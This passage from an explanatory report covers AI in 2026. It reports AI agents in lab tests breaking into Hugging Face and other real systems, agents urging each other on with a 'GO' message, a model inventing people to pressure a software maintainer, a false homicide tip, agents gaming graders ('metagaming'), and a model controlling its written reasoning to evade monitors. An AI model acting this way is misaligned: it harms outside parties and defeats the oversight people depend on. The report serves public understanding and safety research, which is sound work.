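Another partial success came in late 2026, when OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access than any law required, apparently because Anthropic had promised to do so first. In September, Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, which planned to have six people there for four months. They get access to whatever each evaluation needs, and OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information but not findings just because it dislikes them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of employee-level access.

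Labs that believe their own defence should want rules that also bind careless competitors, since such rules would remove the reason for hurrying. In 2026 Amodei argued for rules that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). Critics suspect that such rules would also protect Anthropic from new competitors. They might, but Anthropic would have to pass the same tests, and a regulator could make it stop in the one situation where it no longer promises to do so voluntarily.

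## Summer and autumn 2026: agents exceed their limits, and lab staff ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers to look for the answers to their test. A week after OpenAI disclosed this, more than 1,100 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help prepare a way to slow AI development. Over the following months, Anthropic and a British government institute reported incidents of their own. The known damage was limited, but some of the agents had worked for days or weeks before anyone stopped them.

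### Why an agent's mistakes cost more

If a chatbot misreads an invoice, a clerk still has to act on its answer before any money moves. An agent with its own login to the payment system can send the money before anyone checks the invoice. The damage then depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long they go unnoticed.

Suppose an agent pays 50 invoices a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If a clerk must approve every payment, she has a chance to stop each bad one, about one every two days. If she only checks the ledger once a month, about ten wrong payments will have gone out before she looks. Approving every payment is safer, but it takes up much of the time the agent would otherwise save.

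Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, raised this problem in April 2025, as well as the question of who is responsible for an agent's actions. He told Axios that nobody had worked out how much network access an AI employee should have, and he wanted tools that show what its account is doing. Fifteen months later, neither OpenAI nor the British institute had suitable monitoring for the tests that went wrong.

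### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave them no direct internet access, but ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the most they could do. The agents reached the internet anyway, and some attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions.

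They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

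Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI's security staff began investigating an alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI had improved the monitors with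 hindsight.

The agents were cheating on a test, and there is no sign that they had a larger plan. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed. But some had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

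The agents also encouraged one another to exceed their limits. OpenAI had intended many of them to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. One agent recognised that it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and paused, then carried on when another agent sent it the word "GO". An accounts agent would make the same mistake if it treated another agent's message as permission to pay a supplier. Other agents refused to take part in the attack, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

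A model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, which is reassuring for customers. But labs have to train and test their strongest models before customers get them, and OpenAI had not extended all those protections to its own tests.

Besides pausing training, as described in the previous section, OpenAI has since changed how it runs such work. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible. It now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the work. OpenAI also now rewards models during training for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

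The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. It later added a fourth. Anthropic explained that Claude's instructions in all four cases described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude's actions were therefore more excusable than those of the OpenAI agents, some of which wrote that they were attacking a real company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company has since built that blocks an attempt to escape a test before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

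### A British test and a false murder tip

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, while giving seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had turned off the developers' filters and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. These figures aren't reliable rates, because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

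In the worst case, Mythos tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute's general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer on 28 July, and staff stopped all runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm. The institute now requires a justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

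That last change matters because some prompts had wrongly led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that agents also overstepped in some runs where they could have finished the task as intended.

Mythos might also have thought that the people it was deceiving were fictional. The institute found mixed evidence on this and couldn't be certain when the model understood that it was acting in the real world. That understanding might not have stopped Mythos, since at least one of the OpenAI agents carried on after recognising that its target was real and off limits.

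On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved homicide. Claude filled in the tip form with a false claim that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

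The tip ended up in spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. A clearer instruction might have prevented the tip. In another test, however, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

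Anthropic published these cases on 9 October with several others, some involving US government websites. During a test, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation. In another case, Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher and obtained a state agency's data without paying the usual fee. That case is especially relevant to employers because the model was doing ordinary work.

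Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Persistence is also part of what customers pay for, since an agent that gives up at the first error message isn't much use. The labs therefore have to teach agents to distinguish faults they should work around from rules they should obey, though a web page often looks the same in both cases.

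Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began removing training environments that reward workarounds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases when Anthropic tested them, but the test was fairly easy because the company already knew what to look for.

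### How often agents cheat, and why

These incidents give little idea of how often agents break rules. Serious break-ins seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude found the four incidents already known and nothing else as severe. But Claude may have missed some cases, and the result doesn't cover smaller violations such as those Anthropic reported in October.

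Even a low rate of rule-breaking would matter to an employer that gives agents many tasks. If an agent broke a rule in 1% of its tasks, the chance of at least one violation in 100 tasks would be 63%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%.

One cause is the training described earlier, which makes agents more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for shortcuts and sometimes received high scores for it. One agent copied the program it was meant to recreate.

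Models may also learn a more general habit of pleasing whoever marks their work. The agents that kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy an imaginary check were doing something similar. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about its training or test in order to score higher. In an accounts department, for example, if the grader liked confident notes, a model that had learned to please graders would leave out doubts that the manager wants to hear about.

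Training agents for many kinds of work could make this worse. The bookkeeping example from the section on training data had 25,000 tasks of 500 kinds. A skill useful for only one kind gets practice in 50 tasks, while guessing what the checker will accept could help in all 25,000. The labs are paying for this variety because they want agents that can do many jobs.

### From Anthropic's June essay to "Pacing the Frontier"

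On 4 June, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark. They were mainly worried about AI building its own successors, which the next section covers. They wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expected Anthropic to use that option if other leading labs verifiably did the same. They wrote that Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead.

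Quartz reported that Clark told CNN he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock-market listing that week.

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

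The share of employees who signed the open letter varied by company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. He found xAI's absence conspicuous.

The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They don't ask any company to slow down now, and they don't say what would justify a slowdown, who would decide or what would happen to a lab that refused.

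The vague wording allowed people who disagree about the danger to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao compared the race to a runaway nuclear reaction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was too soft. He wanted it to include the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed, but thought many people wouldn't have signed if it had included the word "stop".

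### Could the labs slow down by themselves?

Critics could object that Amodei and the other signatories run the companies they want to slow down. The signatories answer that competitors would overtake any lab that slowed alone, as in the race model described in the previous section. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

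This is only a partial answer. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that August and was still a leader afterwards. The other companies could also have made a conditional promise like the one in Anthropic's essay. Agreeing on a slowdown among themselves is harder. Geoff Penington, who signed from OpenAI, noted that this raises antitrust issues, because the law restricts agreements between competitors. So the labs have a good reason to involve the government, though they could have offered more themselves.

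Critics also suspect that a slowdown would protect the established labs, and this suspicion has some financial basis. Anthropic spends far more on computing for research and internal use than on serving customers. If every lab had to do less research, the leaders could keep selling their existing models and spend less on developing new ones. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and this would hold back companies that copy its models.

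But a leading lab that pauses while others catch up loses its main selling point, and Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computing it has ordered. Limits on only the most advanced models would let smaller companies close the gap, while limits on everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage. The signatories didn't choose between these, so it's too early to tell whom their proposal would protect.

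### Would China take the lead?

American labs and officials fear that China won't slow down if they do. Chinese developers release strong models that anyone can download, and Axios reports that these are closing the gap with American models. If a Chinese lab took the lead during an American pause, the world might face the same dangers a little later, from companies that American regulators have much less control over.

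The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants governments to pace AI, replies that slowing American labs would slow the Chinese ones too. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use methods discovered in the United States, so they would have less to copy. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group estimates that China's models are four to eight months behind and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It also argues that racing ahead could backfire because American labs can't yet protect their models from theft by a state, so China might get each new model soon after the Americans finished it.

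The one-year estimate depends on how much Chinese labs rely on copying. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official saying the US government sees distillation as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If copying matters less than the AI Futures Project thinks, China might catch up in closer to four to eight months, which is the current gap between the two countries.

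Even four months would allow a pause eight times as long as OpenAI's. Competition with China is therefore a strong reason against a long American halt, but a weak one against a short pause, and an even weaker one against working out how both countries could slow down together.

### What verification would require

Favaro and Clark think a real slowdown would need labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to confirm that the others had stopped. They warn that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A lab can use the same chips and electricity to train a model or to serve customers, so a busy data centre isn't evidence of cheating. An agreement would also have to specify what starts and ends the slowdown, and who settles disputes.

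Within one country, the AI Futures Project would rely on auditors who have the same access as a trusted employee. Under one of its proposals, labs would have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. A lab that now uses 50,000 of its 100,000 chips to improve its models could then use no more than 5,000.

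Auditors would struggle to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, because much research serves both purposes. The group would therefore require labs to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A lab would then have little reason to use that share to secretly improve its models, since its competitors would get the same improvements.

A lab could also exploit the 70% by having a friendly company generate training data with the lab's model and then buying the data back. This could work because a model produces text both when it answers a customer's questions and when it writes training data for its successor. To prevent this, the group would ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' records.

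Auditors might not be enough to verify an agreement between countries, because a government could tamper with the equipment in its own data centres. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop hardware checks, such as devices that monitor data-centre networks, and wants governments to limit the number of chips outside any agreement.

The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, doubts that better technology would solve the main problem. It argues that rival countries wouldn't let each other inspect their most advanced systems, and that nobody could force a powerful country to comply. Favaro and Clark cite the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as evidence that rivals can accept inspections, but they admit that such arrangements took decades to build. The group's objection is stronger against a worldwide halt to all AI work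 than against a limit on a few enormous data centres, which would need far fewer inspections.

### What governments had done by December

The US government mostly tried to control the release of new models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which labs can let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that later that month the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. She describes the policy as having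 few rules and little transparency.

These actions show that Washington can stop a release quickly, but they don't give it a way to check how fast a lab is developing the next model. In September, Amodei and other technology leaders signed what President Trump called a "constitution" for policing themselves. He described it as "morally binding", which is much weaker than legally binding.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face break-in, and a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued the company. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. These cases may begin to answer Clinton's question about responsibility,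 at least when a lab runs its own agent, but they will help less when an employer's purchased agent breaks into a supplier's system.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft wouldn't limit how fast Chinese labs develop AI at home.

The European Union has broader legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers the tests in question, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates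 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. If they are right, the Commission could act against models that labs sell but not against unreleased ones, such as the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

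## Autumn 2026: OpenAI speaks of an AGI era, and AI research is automated first

On 3 September 2026, four weeks after tightening security around the model, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people may one day date the arrival of AGI to this release. Several academics disagreed, and the makers of the test on which Astra got its most striking score declined to back him. OpenAI and Anthropic were also giving agents a growing share of the work of building new models, which will probably affect the race more than whether people call Astra AGI.

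### What Astra does with a computer

Astra operates ordinary programs through the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists tasks such as filling in forms, updating customer records, and installing and troubleshooting software. In a video that Axios describes, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI said Astra could also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return from a wage statement.

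Astra was faster and better at this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, the test of long computer tasks described earlier, Astra earned 72.6% of the available points in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol earned 65.7% in about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows that run across several programs, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%. Astra still failed much of the work. OSWorld 2.0 also gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so agents complete fewer tasks than their scores suggest.

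OpenAI also reported that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its limits. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

But OpenAI admitted that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor for signs of trouble. When the company asked Astra to evade monitoring, it controlled what it wrote better than Sol did on simpler tasks. It could also solve problems in fewer written steps. However, it still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

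This makes Astra's clean record less reassuring. A model might stay within its limits because it has recognised a test, and its written reasoning is one of the few places researchers could find that out. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring this reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how confident labs are in their monitoring.

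### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's best-known result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve all the games. When the test came out earlier in 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

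OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both that score and 62.7% for the same model. The difference comes from the scaffold.

ARC Prize's standard scaffold is the same for every company's model. With it, Astra keeps nothing between moves except the notes it writes for itself. The other scaffold, the "Provider Adapter", uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to compress the history when it gets long.

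| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra scored better at the lowest setting than it did without the adapter at the highest. Retaining its own reasoning evidently helped far more than reasoning for longer. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

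Whether the adapter is fair depends on how the score is used. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet had accepted in July that companies may use general settings available to all their customers, but not tools built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An employer who buys Astra can switch on the same features, so 99.9% is the better guide to what the product can do in such games, while 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies.

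Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different scaffolds. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on the scaffold that gave Sol 7.8%. OpenAI had measured Sol at 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compression. Astra is a large advance over Sol on either comparison.

Astra also learned the games efficiently. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

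Still, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most work, the games have fixed rules and a definite end. An agent that can get past the guards in a game may still misjudge whether a supplier's odd invoice is a mistake or fraud.

### Has AGI arrived?

Speaking for himself, Brockman said that if people look back in a few years and ask when someone created AGI, "I think it might be about this model". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but told reporters that it had arrived in pieces. OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, wrote that "AGI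 has arrived".

On a podcast shortly before the launch, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or close. In May, before Astra came out, Demis Hassabis told Axios that he broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility, and that the coming year of agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*).

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He agreed with Altman about the term, but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition is stable enough to judge the claim by. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model seemed to be a real advance.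 He was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he has advocated for years, but suspected it would have many problems with open-ended work.

Johnson is right that the definitions are vague, but some of them are clear enough to rule Astra out.

| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | No |
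| Hassabis: has all human cognitive abilities, and physical skill | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities | Unclear, mainly because of memory |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI": matches the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks | Arguably |
| ARC Prize: can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently | Shown only for simple games |

The Charter's test is about work, and the evidence there is mixed at best. When Epoch AI tried Astra on its own tasks, it would have rejected the results or sent them back every time. Independent tests by Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as Sol, 61, and put it behind models from Anthropic and Meta. On the firm's version of GDPval, the test of office assignments, Astra's rating fell by roughly 80 points, according to The Next Web and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the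 AGI era*. The ratings use Elo, the system for ranking chess players, in which a gap of *g* points gives the stronger side an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400))

An 80-point lead means graders would prefer Sol's work to its successor's about 61% of the time. But Astra gained about as much on a different test of long office tasks.

Even an AI that did office work perfectly might not meet the Charter's definition of AGI. Anthropic estimates that knowledge work is worth $40 trillion, about a third of the world economy. If Mechanize is right that world wages total $60 trillion, that is closer to two-thirds of what workers earn. So whether knowledge work counts as most valuable work depends on whether it is measured against the whole economy or against wages.

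Hassabis's standard is further away, because Astra has no body and has produced no new theory of physics. But his demand for original discoveries looks closer to being met than it did. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) says that a different OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years.

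Brockman's case is strongest when judged against Google DeepMind's "Competent" level. Even GPT-5.5, an older model, won or tied 85% of its comparisons with experienced professionals on GDPval. AI had probably reached this level before Astra came out if most non-physical tasks resemble GDPval's assignments, but it is still far below it if they resemble the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index, where the best published result is about 16%. An employer can try the agent on the work without settling this question.

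### The clause that gave AGI a price

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft made the definition of AGI a legal question. From 2019, Microsoft had commercial rights only to technology from before AGI. This limit was meant to stop one investor from controlling AGI, which OpenAI had promised would benefit everyone. It also gave the companies opposing interests, because OpenAI could have escaped some of its obligations by declaring AGI, while Microsoft would have gained from never recognising it.

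The Charter's wording was too vague for such a contract. An agreement from 2023 reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, or about $100 billion. The Decoder, citing The Information, noted that OpenAI didn't then expect its first annual profit until 2029. Accountants could apply this test, but it measured commercial success rather than the AI's abilities. A lab that gave away a brilliant AI would fail, even though a company could pass by selling enough of a merely useful product.

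In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said nothing had changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

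By the time Brockman spoke in September, OpenAI could apparently declare AGI without costing Microsoft anything, whereas a year earlier the same declaration could have started a dispute worth billions.

### Why labs automate their own research first

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, and each generation speeds up the next. A lab has good reasons to start with its own research. Much of the work is coding, which agents do best, and a program can often measure whether a change made a model better. The lab's researchers can correct the agents, and the lab doesn't have to persuade a customer to reorganise its work. Automating research also gives the lab better agents for every other kind of work.

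Anthropic told investors that it would fall behind competitors if it didn't use its models this way. OpenAI also hopes that an automated researcher could work on safety. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Pachocki also warns that no lab can responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer. Pachocki's two views are compatible if labs use automated researchers mainly for defence, but the same agents can just as easily speed up the race.

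Suppose a lab's agents keep missing overcharged hours on cleaning invoices, and a researcher decides the problem is worth solving. Agents then make thousands of practice invoices, write the checks, start a training run, watch it for faults and compare the results. The researcher judges whether the improvement is real and adds the method to the next large model. That model can do more of the research on the next problem, with fewer corrections.

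Parts of this already happen. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model called Luna, saving researchers several weeks. The Decoder noted that the prompt was fairly vague. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page safety document for the release doesn't mention Sol's contribution. It is therefore hard to tell how much Sol did by itself.

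The loop doesn't have to run away. Each new generation may take more work than the last, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. If it takes *d* times as much work, and the latest model makes the lab *s* times as fast, then

time for the next generation = time for the last one × *d* / *s*

Suppose the last generation took 12 months. If the next needs 20% more work but the lab works 50% faster, it takes 9.6 months, and at the same rates the one after that takes 7.7. If the next needs 50% more work and the lab works only 20% faster, it takes 15 months, and the one after that almost 19. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first. Nobody knows in advance how much more work each generation will need (*d*), and a shortage of chips could limit the speedup (*s*) however capable the agents become.

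### OpenAI's intern and its 3.1 workdays

OpenAI set two targets in autumn 2025: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern would carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person a few days. The researcher would choose its own questions and need much less supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company had met the first target, by its own measurements, and was making strong progress towards the second.

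It also reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent-workday, so agents ran for about 25 hours in total for every eight hours a person worked.

Kahn described this as more than three days of research *output* for each human day, but the count measures only time. Eight hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent finding a serious fault, and if four agents try the same fix, all four count even if three fail. The figure also leaves out the human time spent checking the results. The average hides large differences between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

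OpenAI's follow-up to *Research acceleration*, from November, is more useful because it estimates how often agents succeed without help.

| Research task | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
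| Writing the code that serves models to users | 25% |

Agents improved quickly, but when working alone they still failed at almost two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a day. The "intern" meets OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that agents still had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

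OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, each gets about 1.7 times as much done. That is only a rough guess from a hypothetical question, but it's a better indication of the agents' value than the 3.1 figure.

### What agents achieve without researchers

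Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not published, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing for experiments and access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

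The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with promising ideas, some very close to the authors' own, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts dozens of times and raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

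Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach. But when the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the first scaffold probably didn't cause them.

A much larger study from December 2026 avoided the problem of reviewers knowing who wrote what by comparing papers blind. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that the study followed 936 agents for 12 weeks and compared their papers with recent human ones. The agents' papers scored higher on rigour and clarity, but 20% of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. The higher rigour scores seem to conflict with the harsh reviews in the smaller study. The most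 likely explanation is that authors who know a question very well notice bad choices of data that other readers miss, and the December study found that agents overlooked errors in their code when reviewers read only the text.

A lack of new ideas may slow automated AI research less than it seems. Agents have beaten the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect, a company that has run agents in the contest, later found that none of its newer runs had produced a fundamentally new method, and that the winning techniques all resembled published ones. But labs have plenty of published ideas that nobody has had time to combine and test. Agents could speed up progress for some time by working through them while people decide where to look next.

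### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best evidence about a whole lab comes from METR, which published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. For about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR access to data on training and computing, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

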